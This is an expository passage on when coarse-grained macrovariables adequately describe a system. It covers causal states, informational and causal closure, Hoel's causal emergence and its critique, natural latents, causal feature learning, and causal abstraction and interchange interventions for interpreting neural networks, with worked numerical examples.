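We can check a chain for lumpability only if we know its microstates. Scientists often have just a record of past observations, and they need to know how much of the record to keep. James Crutchfield and Karl Young proposed an answer in 1989, and Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield later developed the theory. They grouped histories instead of states. Two histories h and k belong to the same causal state if

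P(future | h) = P(future | k)

for every possible future of every length.

A fair coin has only one causal state, because every history of tosses gives the same forecast. A sequence that strictly alternates between heads and tails has two, one for histories ending in heads and one for those ending in tails. If we see only whether the altered three-state chain is in A or B, the forecast depends on how long ago the chain was last in A. Every extra step in B changes the forecast a little, so each length of stay has its own causal state, and there are infinitely many of them. A poor coarse-graining can therefore make a simple process harder to describe.

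Causal states are the smallest summary that loses no information about the future. Merging two histories with the same forecast loses nothing. But suppose the next observation is A with probability 0.5 after one history and 0.25 after another, and the two histories are equally common. Once they are merged, the best forecast is 0.375, which is wrong in both cases. On average, merging them loses about 0.05 bits of information about the next observation, where one bit is the uncertainty about a single toss of a fair coin. A summary that forecasts as well as the full record can therefore merge only histories with the same forecast. Causal states merge all of those, so any other equally good summary must keep every distinction they keep, and perhaps some useless ones.

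Causal states always form a Markov chain, even when the observations do not. The present causal state and the next observation together determine the next causal state, so an observer can update the state without rereading earlier observations. Crutchfield and Young called the causal states and their transition probabilities the ε-machine of the process. Researchers have since found a closely related summary, the belief state, inside transformers, the type of network used in modern language models.

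The word "causal" is too strong in many applications. A falling barometer is excellent evidence of a coming storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. Rosas and colleagues accept that causal states can be used to predict the results of interventions only if the record covers the whole system, or if its conditional probabilities stay the same when someone intervenes. Otherwise, causal states are the best available guess about causes.

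### Closed levels

Rosas and colleagues ask when adding a complete record of the microstates X to a record of a macrovariable Z would not improve predictions of Z. Their example is computer software. When a program executes c = a + b, the new value of c depends on the values of a and b, but not on the spin of the electrons in the transistors. They define three senses in which a macroscopic process can be self-contained like this.

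Informational closure means that the microscopic record does not help anyone predict the macrovariable. In terms of mutual information, the number of bits that one thing tells us about another,

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z).

The four-state chain with the coin-like cells fails this test because the past of Z gives no information about Z's next value, while the past of X gives one bit.

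Grouping histories of Z by what they imply about Z's future gives Z's causal states. Histories of X can also be grouped by what they imply about Z's future, which picks out the microscopic differences that matter for predicting Z. Z is causally closed if the two sets of groups match one to one, which means that every difference that matters for predicting Z is visible in Z's own history.

Rosas and colleagues proved that this condition is equivalent to informational closure, although it seems more demanding because it requires matching structures as well as equally good predictions. The proof relies on causal states being minimal. The record of X contains the record of Z, so forecasts of Z from X are at least as good as forecasts from Z. If they are no better, Z's own causal states completely summarise what X implies about Z's future. Only one such summary is smallest, so the two groupings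 coincide.

Computational closure holds when the present causal state of X's ε-machine determines the present causal state of Z's, which means that Z's machine is a coarse-grained version of X's. Coarse-graining the data and then building a machine from it therefore gives the same result as building the detailed machine and then coarse-graining that.

For a macrovariable that depends only on the present microstate, causal closure implies computational closure, but not the other way round. In the example of the coin-like cells, Z's machine has a single causal state, as it does for any sequence of fair coin tosses, and a single state can trivially be worked out from anything. Z's machine is therefore a coarse-graining of X's machine, even though knowing X would let us predict exactly what Z will do next. Rosas and colleagues also found that, apart from some technical conditions, causal closure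 corresponds to strong lumpability of X's causal states and computational closure to weak lumpability. Causal closure is therefore a much better guide to whether a generalisation will last, since computational closure may fail if the system starts from an unusual distribution of states.

### Four molecules in two chambers

One of the paper's case studies is the Ehrenfest model, a simple model of a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability q and otherwise stays where it is. Suppose there are four molecules and q is one half. If H stands for the left chamber and T for the right, the microstates are the same sixteen sequences as for the four coins, and the number of molecules on the left replaces the number of heads.

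Suppose three molecules are on the left. The chosen molecule is one of them with probability 3/4 and moves half the time, so the number on the left falls to two with probability 3/8. Similarly, it rises to four with probability 1/8 and stays at three with probability 1/2. These probabilities are the same for all four realisers, whichever molecule is on the right. The same holds for every other starting number, so the chain is strongly lumpable and "number on the left" is closed in all three senses.

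The red-blue grouping, in which HHHH, THTT and TTHH are red and all other microstates are blue, fails because blue microstates differ in their probability of turning red in one step. The probability is 1/8 from HHHT, which can reach HHHH, and 0 from HTHT, which cannot reach any red microstate.

Closure makes a system easier to control and simulate. Someone who can set the present number of molecules on the left has all the control over the future number that is possible, whichever molecules they move. With 40 molecules there are about 1.1 trillion microstates, but simulating a chain with 41 states gives exactly the right probabilities for the number on the left.

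The four molecules have other closed descriptions besides "number on the left". We could record only how uneven the split is (4–0, 3–1 or 2–2), but not which chamber has more, or only whether the number on the left is odd or even. Both descriptions are closed. The first is coarser than "number on the left", and the second is coarser still. Following a single molecule and ignoring the other three also gives a closed description, because that molecule changes chambers with probability 1/8 at each step wherever the others are. This description is neither coarser nor finer than "number on the left".

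Closed levels of this kind form a lattice, meaning that any two have a closest closed level that is coarser than both and a closest one that is finer than both, even if neither of the two is coarser than the other. The finest level is the full microstate, and the coarsest is a single cell that contains everything.

Not every level in the lattice is worth studying. When q is one half, the odd-or-even description is as random as a fair coin, so it is closed only because nothing about its future can be predicted. Rosas and colleagues notice the same problem with pure noise, which is always closed, and with a system that contains two copies of one process, which appear as two levels. They therefore prefer to compare the levels' ε-machines. The odd-or-even description then has the same machine as the single cell that contains everything, and the two copies share a machine.

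Another case study is closer to the artificial networks that researchers want to understand. A Hopfield network is a simple model of memory with n neurons, each either on (+1) or off (−1). To store a set of patterns, its designer sets the connections between neurons according to how often the patterns give them the same sign. The macrovariables are the overlaps between the network's present state and each stored pattern. If pᵢ is the value of neuron i in one pattern and Xᵢ is its present value, the overlap with that pattern is

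Z = (p₁X₁ + p₂X₂ + … + pₙXₙ) / n,

which is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 if there is no relation. The total input to each neuron turns out to depend on the present state only through these overlaps. A network of 1,000 neurons with five stored patterns has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ microstates, but five numbers suffice to give the probabilities of its next state.

The macrovariables were fairly easy to find here because the designer built the patterns into the connections. Nobody chooses the weights of a network that learns from data, so there is no list of patterns to start from. Rosas and colleagues admit that applying their theory to data from large systems is not straightforward, since it requires estimating potentially enormous ε-machines.

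### Effective information

Closure allows a coarse description to be as good as the microscopic one for predicting its own future. Erik Hoel has argued that it can be better. His measure is effective information, which Giulio Tononi had introduced in research on consciousness. An experimenter sets the system to a state picked at random, with every state equally likely, and looks at the next state. Effective information is the mutual information between the state that the experimenter set and the state that followed:

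EI = (uncertainty about the next state) − (average uncertainty that remains once we know which state was set).

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, gives an example with eight states. From any of the first seven, the system moves to one of those seven with equal probability. From the eighth, it always stays where it is. If the experimenter picks each state one time in eight, all eight next states are equally likely, so the uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If we know that the experimenter set one of the first seven states, log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits of uncertainty remain, and if we know it was the eighth, none remains. The average is 7/8 × 2.81 ≈ 2.46 bits, so effective information is about 0.54 bits. (Hoel's own figure is 0.55.)

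Grouping the first seven states into one cell and leaving the eighth alone gives two cells, neither of which ever leads to the other. If the experimenter sets each cell half the time, we have one bit of uncertainty about the next cell, and knowing which cell was set removes it. Effective information has risen from 0.54 bits to 1 bit. Hoel calls such an increase causal emergence. If we add more states to the group of seven, the microscopic effective information falls towards zero while the macroscopic value stays at 1 bit.

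Hoel explains the gain by comparing the system to a noisy communication line. If a sender uses each of the eight states as a separate message, seven of them arrive scrambled, but if the sender uses only two messages, "the group" and "the eighth", the receiver can always tell which was sent. Claude Shannon showed that a line has a fixed capacity, the most information it can carry when the sender uses its inputs in the best proportions. In Hoel's view, a macroscopic description is like a code that uses more of that capacity.

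But the two calculations do not use the inputs in the same proportions. In the microscopic one, the experimenter sets one of the first seven states 7/8 of the time and the eighth state 1/8 of the time. In the macroscopic one, each cell gets half. Suppose we keep the original proportions and give the cells weights of 7/8 and 1/8. The uncertainty about the next cell is then

7/8 × log₂(8/7) + 1/8 × log₂ 8 ≈ 0.17 + 0.375 ≈ 0.54 bits,

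and none remains once we know which cell was set. Effective information is 0.54 bits, exactly as before the grouping. We can also do this the other way round. If we leave the eight states separate, but set the eighth half the time and each of the others one time in fourteen, the microscopic description gives 1 bit too. The whole gain came from changing the weights. This is true in general, because merging states can never increase mutual information as long as the weights stay the same.

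The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this objection, and *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) concedes its central point, that overall effective information does not rise at the macroscopic level if the weights are the frequencies with which states actually occur. The paper replies that many other measures of causation rise under various choices of weights, and that even with observed frequencies some individual transitions become more informative, although the average does not. This makes the effect less dependent on one formula, but it hardly strengthens the original example. With weights of 7/8 and 1/8, a step within the group carries 0.19 bits both before and after the grouping, and a step from the eighth state to itself carries 3 bits both times.

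Hoel had already considered the objection that the experimenter imposes the weights. He replied that nature may also drive a system with a regular pattern of inputs, and that some of these patterns might fit a macroscopic description. That may well be true of particular systems, but someone would have to measure the inputs from their surroundings to find out, and it gives no general reason for equal weights.

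He later revised the theory, and *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) states that the original version needed the assumption of equal weights to detect causal emergence. The revised version still recommends equal weights but claims to detect causal emergence without relying on them. It argues that if weights could not differ between levels, anyone measuring the causal link between a light switch and a bulb would have to weight the switch's positions by the number of atoms involved, which would be absurd. This is a good reason to let experimenters choose weights that suit their question, but a poor reason to compare the answer with a microscopic figure calculated with different weights and credit the difference to the grouping. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) discusses criticism from the philosopher Joe Dewhurst, who thinks that causal emergence tells us about our explanations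 and not about what causes what.

Effective information also has a weakness that matters more for multiple realisability, which is that it can hide differences between realisers. Hoel intervenes on a cell by averaging over interventions on its members. Suppose we change the seventh state so that it moves to the eighth with probability 0.1, while the first six still never do. The grouping is no longer lumpable, since the chance of leaving the group depends on which state the system is in. Effective information still rises from about 0.52 bits to about 0.95 bits when we group the seven states. A high score means that the cells have strong and distinct effects on average, so someone who wants to generalise from one realiser to another has to check for closure separately.

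Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, split effective information into the parts that single variables contribute and a part that they contribute only together. In the matching machine, which answered "yes" if two numbers were both odd or both even, all the effective information is in the joint part. If odd and even numbers are equally common, we learn nothing about the answer from either number alone, but knowing both gives us one bit. A macrovariable "the two match" would carry that bit by itself. Yang and colleagues describe causal emergence as this kind of compression, where a coarse description absorbs the joint effects of several low-level variables. This seems a more modest and more useful claim than that a coarse description can be causally more informative than a detailed one, and it does not depend on comparing two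 sets of weights.

### Natural latents

Two people may make the same predictions about a system but describe it with different variables. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which a latent variable in one person's model must also be present in the other's, perhaps in a different form. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly.

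Consider a dealer who picks a pack of cards with either red or blue backs, deals a card, returns it, shuffles, and deals another card from the same pack. The two cards are our observations, X₁ and X₂. The colour of the pack satisfies two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know the colour, the two cards are independent. Seeing that the first is the queen of hearts tells us nothing more about the second.
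- Redundancy: each card alone is enough to determine the colour.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that satisfies both conditions a natural latent. Adding detail to a latent tends to make mediation easier to satisfy but redundancy harder. A complete list of what was dealt satisfies mediation, but nobody could work it out from one card. A latent that always has the same value satisfies redundancy, but it cannot explain why the backs match.

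Suppose that Alice's model uses the colour of the pack as its latent, while Bob's uses another, such as the shop where the dealer bought the pack. Both models make the same predictions about the cards, and Bob's latent also satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice's latent must then be a function of Bob's, so anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can work out the colour. The two cards are independent once Bob's latent is fixed, so it must account for everything they have in common. That includes the colour, because each card reveals it. Bob's latent can still make distinctions that Alice's ignores, such as between two shops that both sell only red packs.

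They also proved the converse. If Alice wants a guarantee that holds for every latent Bob might use, her latent has to be natural. Bob could use the first card as his latent, since the two cards are independent once we know the first, so Alice's latent has to be a function of the first card. Bob could also use the second card, so Alice's latent has to be a function of that too, which is the redundancy condition.

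Exact natural latents are uncommon, but the theorem still holds approximately when its conditions are nearly met. If the dealer does not return the first card, the second cannot be the same card, so the two are no longer quite independent given the colour. The error is log₂(52/51), or about 0.03 bits. If Alice's latent is nearly natural and Bob's nearly satisfies mediation, then Bob's latent leaves only a little uncertainty about Alice's. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 tosses. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, so by the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

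Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example is temperature. In a gas at equilibrium, either of two well-separated chunks gives a very precise estimate of the temperature. Given the temperature, the molecules in one chunk are roughly independent of those in the other, because their motion is chaotic. Temperature should therefore be an approximate natural latent over the chunks. Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive argument and do not calculate the errors for a gas. If the argument is right, it helps explain why people who know nothing of each other's theories could arrive at the same variable.

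Natural latents give a reason to group the states in Hoel's example, even though the grouping adds no information. Let the two observations be the present and next states of the eight-state system. Either one tells us whether the system is in the group of seven, since it never enters or leaves that group. Once we know that, the two states are independent, because every member of the group leads to all seven with equal probability. "In the group or not" is therefore an exact natural latent between the present and next states, whatever probabilities we give the eight starting states, as long as each can occur.

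A closed macrovariable need not be a natural latent, however. In the first three-state chain, the cells A and B are closed, but we cannot determine from the next state which cell the chain was in before. A latent shared exactly between two moments must keep the same value at both, while a closed variable may change as long as its current value fixes the probabilities of the change.

How far the theorem applies to real observers depends on its assumptions. Alice and Bob have to make the same predictions about the two observations, at least approximately, and they have to agree on how to divide the world into those two parts. Bob's latent has to explain everything that connects the two observations. There may also be no natural latent to find. Suppose two weather stations each report rain on half of all days and agree on three days out of four. The only thing we can work out with certainty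 from either report alone is a constant, which cannot explain why they agree so often.

When Bob is a neural network, the guarantee also leaves open how the colour depends on his latent. The colour is a function of the latent, but that function may be complicated, and there may be no particular neuron or direction that stands for the colour. Bob could use the first card as his latent and have no separate record of its colour. To translate between Alice and Bob, someone would still have to find the function.

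### Which closed grouping a learner will find

A learner can predict the number of molecules on the left in many ways. It could keep only the present number, keep all sixteen microstates separate, or follow the first molecule individually and count how many of the other three are on the left. All of these descriptions are closed and give perfect forecasts of the number, so we cannot infer from the learner's success which one it uses. If the first molecule hardly ever moved in the examples it learned from, the learner may have picked up a proxy instead.

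Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a learner that can carry only limited information between its inputs and its predictions will tend to represent natural latents, because they are the smallest variables that explain the connection. A learner whose conclusions must hold when individual inputs are lost should also favour them, because they can be recovered from any of the parts. Both suggestions are plausible, but their paper does not prove them, and a large network may not be short of capacity.

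A neural network can learn a good grouping from data if its designers make it look for one. In *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence* (2022), researchers trained a network on 50,000 samples from a Markov chain whose last state stands apart from the other seven. They varied the number of macrovariables the network could use, and at the setting with the most causal emergence, it grouped the first seven states together and left the eighth alone. Yang and colleagues describe a successor, NIS+, that searches for the coarse-graining with the highest effective information. These results don't show that a network trained only to label images or predict words would learn such a grouping, since nothing in its training rewards causal emergence.

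Animals also have to choose a coarse description, without a designer to choose it for them. *Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism* (Flack, 2017) describes a group of macaques that fight often and with varying results. After a history of fights, a monkey that expects to lose to another signals subordination to it in a peaceful moment. The signal summarises many fights and changes much more slowly than their outcomes do, and the monkeys seem to keep rough track of how many signals they have received and from whom. Flack distinguishes this coarse-graining by the animals from the kind that scientists impose on a system. A biologist with a complete record of the fights could summarise it in many ways, but she could find out which summary the monkeys used only by watching what they responded to.

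## Mathematical conditions for interventions at two levels to agree

For many years doctors treated the total amount of cholesterol in the blood as an important factor in heart disease. Researchers tested this by putting patients on diets that raised or lowered the total. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues recount in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) that some of these experiments found that a higher total made heart disease more likely, while others found that it made it less likely. The results conflicted because total cholesterol was the wrong choice of macrovariable. Changing a system, and not just forecasting it, requires macrovariables for which setting the variable to a given value has a definite effect.

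### Total cholesterol

Blood contains two main kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL. The current consensus is that LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient's risk score is 2 × LDL − HDL.

| LDL | HDL | Total | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 60 | 200 | 220 |
| 160 | 40 | 200 | 280 |

Both patients have a total of 200, but their scores differ by 60. If a doctor asks what would happen if she set a patient's total to 200, the question has no answer until she specifies how much of it would be LDL. For the patient in the first row, a diet that adds 20 units of LDL raises the total to 220 and the score to 260. A diet that adds 20 units of HDL also raises the total to 220, but lowers the score to 200. The conflicting experiments may therefore each have been right about the diet they tested.

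Total cholesterol fails because its realisers differ in their effect on the disease, which violates Woodward's conditional irrelevance, and not because it is multiply realisable. The score is also a macrovariable with many realisers, since LDL 150 with HDL 80 and LDL 130 with HDL 40 both give a score of 220.

Total cholesterol would have a definite effect on the score if LDL made up 70% of everyone's cholesterol, whatever their diet. The score would then always be 1.1 times the total, so setting the total to 200 would always give a score of 220. Whether a macrovariable has definite effects therefore depends on which interventions are possible.

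### Grouping causes by their effects

The cholesterol example suggests a recipe for building a macrovariable instead of guessing one. Krzysztof Chalupka, Frederick Eberhardt and Pietro Perona developed it under the name of causal feature learning. They put two microstates x and y in the same cell if setting the system to either has the same effect E:

P(E | do(x)) = P(E | do(y)).

Here do(x) means setting the microstate to x, rather than finding the system in x. In the cholesterol example, all combinations with the same value of 2 × LDL − HDL are in one cell. Every realiser of a cell then has the same effect by construction.

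Someone who can only watch the system can form a similar grouping without the "do":

P(E | x) = P(E | y).

The two groupings differ when something else influences both the microstate and the effect. Suppose a trainer shows a pigeon cards that are red or grey, with or without a striped border. He uses striped cards whenever the pigeon is hungry, which is half the time, and plain ones otherwise. The pigeon ignores the borders and pecks with probability 0.2, plus 0.4 if the card is red, plus 0.3 if the pigeon is hungry.

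| Card | Chance of a peck when the trainer chooses the card | Chance of a peck when an experimenter sets the card |
|---|---|---|
| Grey, plain | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Grey, striped | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Red, plain | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Red, striped | 0.9 | 0.75 |

An observer who doesn't know about the hunger finds four kinds of card. Stripes predict pecking but do not cause it, so an experimenter who chooses cards without regard to hunger finds only two kinds, red and grey.

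In this example, the experimenter's grouping merges some of the observer's cells and splits none. Chalupka, Eberhardt and Perona proved that this is almost always so, with exceptions only when probabilities happen to be exactly equal. For example, if hunger added 0.4 instead of 0.3, the probability of a peck would be 0.6 for both striped grey cards and plain red ones. The observer would then put them in one cell, although setting the card to red would still make a peck more likely.

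The theorem saves a great deal of experimental work because researchers can first sort the microstates by observation, then test one member of each cell and merge the cells that have the same effect. But the theorem concerns exact probabilities. If hunger added 0.39, the two probabilities would be 0.59 and 0.6, and researchers would need many thousands of cards to tell them apart. With less data, they could easily merge the two cells by mistake, and testing one card would not reveal the error.

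### Exact transformation

Causal feature learning handles one cause and one effect. A description of a calculation usually has several variables that affect one another, so we need a condition on whole causal models. Rubenstein and colleagues proposed one that allows for chance. Let X be the variables of a low-level model and Y those of a high-level one. Two functions connect the models:

- τ translates each low-level state into a high-level state.
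- ω translates each allowed low-level intervention into a high-level intervention.

The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level one if, for every allowed intervention i,

P(τ(X) | do(i)) = P(Y | do(ω(i))).

On the left side, we intervene on the details and then translate the result to the high level. On the right side, we translate the intervention first and then work entirely at the high level. For example, we could heat a gas by changing the motion of every molecule and then calculate its new temperature and pressure, or we could reason about temperature and pressure from the start. Both methods must give the same probabilities.

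Rubenstein and colleagues also place two conditions on ω. Every high-level intervention must have at least one low-level counterpart, since otherwise the high-level model would include actions that nobody could carry out. And if one low-level intervention adds to another, its translation must add to the other's translation or leave it unchanged. This lets people reason about a series of interventions without going back to the low-level details.

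Their example of a room with two light bulbs shows that agreement between the two levels depends on which interventions are allowed. Each bulb is on or off with equal probability. People can remove bulbs but can't reach the switches. Suppose we describe the bulbs by the number that are lit. Removing both sets this number to zero. Removing one leaves it at zero or one with equal probability, which fixing the number at a single value can't reproduce. The number of lit bulbs therefore works as a description if people always remove both bulbs together, but not if they can remove just one.

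### Two loopholes

Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern argued in 2019 that exact transformation is too permissive. The survey *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024) describes their alternative as a series of increasingly strict definitions. Two small examples show why a stricter definition is needed.

If we can choose ω freely, we can make the equation hold by letting the translated interventions fix the outcome as well as the cause. For example, we could translate "set LDL to 140 and HDL to 60" as "set the total to 200 and the risk score to 220", and "set LDL to 160 and HDL to 40" as "set the total to 200 and the risk score to 280". If these are the only allowed interventions, the equation holds and total cholesterol passes the test. Beckers and Halpern prevent this by deriving ω from τ. Setting LDL and HDL fixes the total, but the score still follows from the model's rules,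 so the translated intervention may set only the total. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) restricts the same freedom in a different framework, where the map between the models also determines how causal effects translate.

The other loophole is a convenient choice of probabilities. The matching machine from earlier answers "yes" if its two numbers are both odd or both even. Suppose we model only the first number and treat the second as background noise that is odd half the time. The machine then says "yes" half the time whatever the first number is. A model in which the first number has no influence on the answer therefore gives the same probabilities under every intervention and counts as an exact transformation. If the second number were odd 60% of the time, the probability of "yes" would depend on whether the first number was odd, and this model would no longer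 qualify. Beckers and Halpern's stricter definitions require the two levels to match for each setting of the background, not just on average.

### Constructive abstraction

Constructive abstraction is the strictest definition in the series, and it formalises the simplest picture of a macrovariable. Each high-level variable V has its own cluster of low-level variables, and no two clusters overlap. A function π_V maps the values of the cluster to a value of V. The description omits low-level variables that belong to no cluster. Together, the functions π determine τ. They also determine ω, because setting a whole cluster to some value corresponds to setting V to the value π_V assigns it.

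Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition for models without chance as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

L is the low-level model, H is the high-level model, and Run gives the values of all variables under a given intervention. The equation must hold for every intervention i that ω translates.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), a longer paper on the theory, breaks every translation of this kind into three operations: ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. Bubble sort, which orders a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours, illustrates each. A complete model contains every comparison and swap. If we ignore these, we still have the list after each pass. If we then merge the successive versions of the list and keep only the value on which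 they settle, we are left with the unsorted list and the sorted one. At that level, we can no longer tell bubble sort from any other method that sorts correctly.

It is easy to merge too many values. The same paper describes a small network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers. For the inputs 7 and 3, the hidden activations are ReLU(7 − 3) = 4, ReLU(3 − 7) = 0 and 7 + 3 = 10, and the output is half their sum, which is 7. Geiger and colleagues first remove the third neuron by letting the output use the inputs directly. They then merge the other two neurons into one variable, whose value here is (4, 0), and finally reduce this variable to a record of which input is larger. The high-level rule outputs the first number if it is larger and the second otherwise.

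The last step is not a constructive abstraction, although the paper presents every step as one. The inputs 7 and 3 give the hidden pair (4, 0), and the inputs 5 and 3 give (2, 0). Both pairs realise "the first is larger". If we keep the inputs 7 and 3 but overwrite (4, 0) with (2, 0), the network's output falls to (2 + 0 + 7 + 3)/2 = 6. At the high level, this intervention changes nothing, since the first number is still recorded as the larger, so the output should still be 7. The two models agree for every pair of inputs but disagree under this intervention, because the rest of the network also depends on how much larger the first number is.

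### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a network for which merging values does work. Its task, which comes from psychology, is to decide whether the relation within one pair of objects, same or different, is also the relation within a second pair. The answer is "yes" for a pair of circles and a pair of squares, and also for a circle with a square and a star with a triangle. It is "no" for two circles followed by a star and a triangle. Humans and chimpanzees can learn this task, but pigeons have so far failed to.

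The hypothesised algorithm has three steps. It checks whether the first pair is the same and stores the result as B₁, does likewise for the second pair and B₂, and answers "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal. The network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. In the first hidden layer,

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁),
h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

At most one of h₁ and h₂ is positive, and their sum is the size of the difference between x₁ and x₂. Call this sum s, and let t be the sum of h₃ and h₄. The second hidden layer depends on the first only through these sums. Its neurons have the activations ReLU(s − t), ReLU(t − s), s and t. The output neuron weights them by 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, so its activation is

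y = ReLU(|s − t| − 0.99(s + t)),

and the answer is "yes" if y is zero.

Suppose each input is 0 or 1. The hidden pair (h₁, h₂) is then (0, 0) if the first two inputs are the same, (1, 0) if they are 1 and 0, and (0, 1) if they are 0 and 1. The activation patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) both realise "different". Both make s equal to 1, so nothing in the rest of the network can depend on which occurred.

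At least one copy of the paper gives the last two weights as +0.99. The table shows why they have to be negative.

| First pair | Second pair | s | t | y with −0.99 | y with +0.99 | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Different | Same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.99 | No |
| Same | Different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.99 | No |
| Different | Different | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.98 | Yes |

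With +0.99, the network would wrongly output "no" when both pairs differ. Geiger and colleagues' formula for a larger network of the same kind has a minus sign here.

To test the abstraction, let the inputs be 0, 0, 1, 0, so that the first two are the same, the last two are different, and the answer is "no". If we overwrite (h₁, h₂) with (1, 0), its value when the first two inputs are 1 and 0, then s becomes 1 and the answer becomes "yes". Overwriting it with (0, 1) has the same result. In the algorithm, both interventions correspond to setting B₁ to "different", which also changes the answer to "yes". Each half of the first hidden layer has only three possible values, so there are nine combinations, and the two levels agree on all of them.

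An interchange intervention replaces part of a network's activation on one input with the value it takes on another, the source. For their larger network, Geiger and colleagues use three shapes in place of 0 and 1. This gives 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of an input and a source when one variable is overwritten, and 531,441 combinations when two variables are overwritten, each from its own source. They provide code that checks the network against the algorithm. Checking every combination is possible only because the set of inputs is tiny.

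### Where the abstraction stops

The small network's agreement with the algorithm depends on two restrictions, one of which limits the activations that an experimenter may impose. The function for B₁ gives "same" whenever h₁ and h₂ are equal. Suppose someone sets both to 1, which no input does. By that function the first pair counts as the same, but s is 2. If the second pair is also the same, the output is 2 − 0.99 × 2 = 0.02, so the network answers "no" where the algorithm answers "yes". Geiger, Harding and Icard avoid this by allowing π to be undefined for some values. Their definition of a constructive abstraction covers only the hidden values that some permitted input produces, whereas Beckers and Halpern had required π to cover every value.

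The other restriction concerns the inputs. If they can be any numbers, s and t can take many values, and the network makes a mistake when both pairs differ but by very unequal amounts. Suppose s is larger than t, and t is not zero. The output is positive if

s − t > 0.99(s + t),
0.01s > 1.99t,
s > 199t.

The network's answer is therefore wrong when one difference is more than 199 times the other. For the inputs 200, 0, 1, 0, the differences are 200 and 1, and the output is 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01. The numbers in each pair are different, so the algorithm's answer is "yes", but the network's is "no".

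The abstraction holds if the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 199, because no difference is then more than 199 times another unless the smaller is zero, in which case "no" is correct. It fails for whole numbers from 0 to 200. Keeping the inputs small does not help if they can be fractions. Between 0 and 1, for example, one pair can differ by 1 and the other by 0.001. For the abstraction to hold, there must be a limit on how small a non-zero difference can be relative to the largest.

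Changing the weight would move the limit. With −0.999, the network would cope with differences up to 1,999 times as large as one another. With −1 there would be no limit, but the network would then answer "yes" even when just one pair differed, because s − s is zero. So the claim "this network implements the algorithm" is incomplete unless it specifies the inputs for which it is supposed to hold. Here we could work out the range from the weights, but for a network with millions of learned weights, researchers usually know only whether the claim holds for the inputs they tested.

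### Approximate abstraction

If we draw the four inputs at random from the whole numbers 0 to 200, the small network gives the wrong answer about once in a million times. Under the exact definitions, even this is a failure. That standard is too strict to be useful for a network that learned its weights from data, which is bound to make a few mistakes.

The definition of approximate abstraction in *Causal Abstraction* therefore replaces the equation with a score:

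S over i ~ P of Sim(τ(Run(L_i)), Run(H_ω(i))).

Sim compares the two states that the exact definition required to be equal. P is a probability distribution over the interventions we expect, and S is a statistic, such as the average, that summarises the comparisons in one number. A lower score is better if Sim measures distance, and a higher score is better if it measures similarity.

Suppose a machine adds two whole numbers, while a high-level model rounds each of them down to a multiple of ten before adding. For 27 and 15, the machine's total is 42, which rounds down to 40, but the high-level total is 20 + 10 = 30. The two levels differ by ten whenever the last digits add up to ten or more. This happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, so if all pairs are equally likely, the average difference is 4.5.

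Each of the three choices affects the result. If the last digits were never above 4, the rounding would never matter, and the same high-level model would be exact. If we took the largest distance instead of the average, as Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern did in a 2019 paper, the score would be 10. An average can also hide a rare failure. The small network with inputs up to 200 has an average accuracy of 99.9999%, but it would fail on a worst-case measure. The worst case seems the better choice when a single mistake could be serious, but nobody can calculate it for a large network by sampling inputs.

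The most common score in work on neural networks is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. Sim is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they do not, and S is the average of Sim. If the value written in always comes from the same input that the network is already processing, the intervention changes nothing, and IIA is the same as ordinary accuracy. A high IIA is informative only to the extent that P includes interventions that should change the answer.

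### Variables spread across neurons

In a constructive abstraction, every high-level variable has a cluster of neurons to itself. This is rare in trained networks, where one neuron often encodes several features. The main contribution of *Causal Abstraction* is to extend the theory to variables that share neurons.

One of the paper's examples is a network that outputs 1 if its two inputs are both 1. Its two hidden neurons contain the inputs as a pair of coordinates, but on axes that have been turned by 20°:

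| Inputs | Hidden neurons |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.94, −0.34 |
| 0, 1 | 0.34, 0.94 |
| 1, 1 | 1.28, 0.60 |

Suppose we want to change the network's record of the first input from 0 to 1 and leave the second alone. If the second input is 0, the hidden neurons have to go from (0, 0) to (0.94, −0.34). If it is 1, they have to go from (0.34, 0.94) to (1.28, 0.60). No fixed value for either neuron is right in both cases, so an ordinary intervention cannot make this change. We can make it by turning the axes back by 20°, setting the first coordinate to 1, and returning to the original axes.

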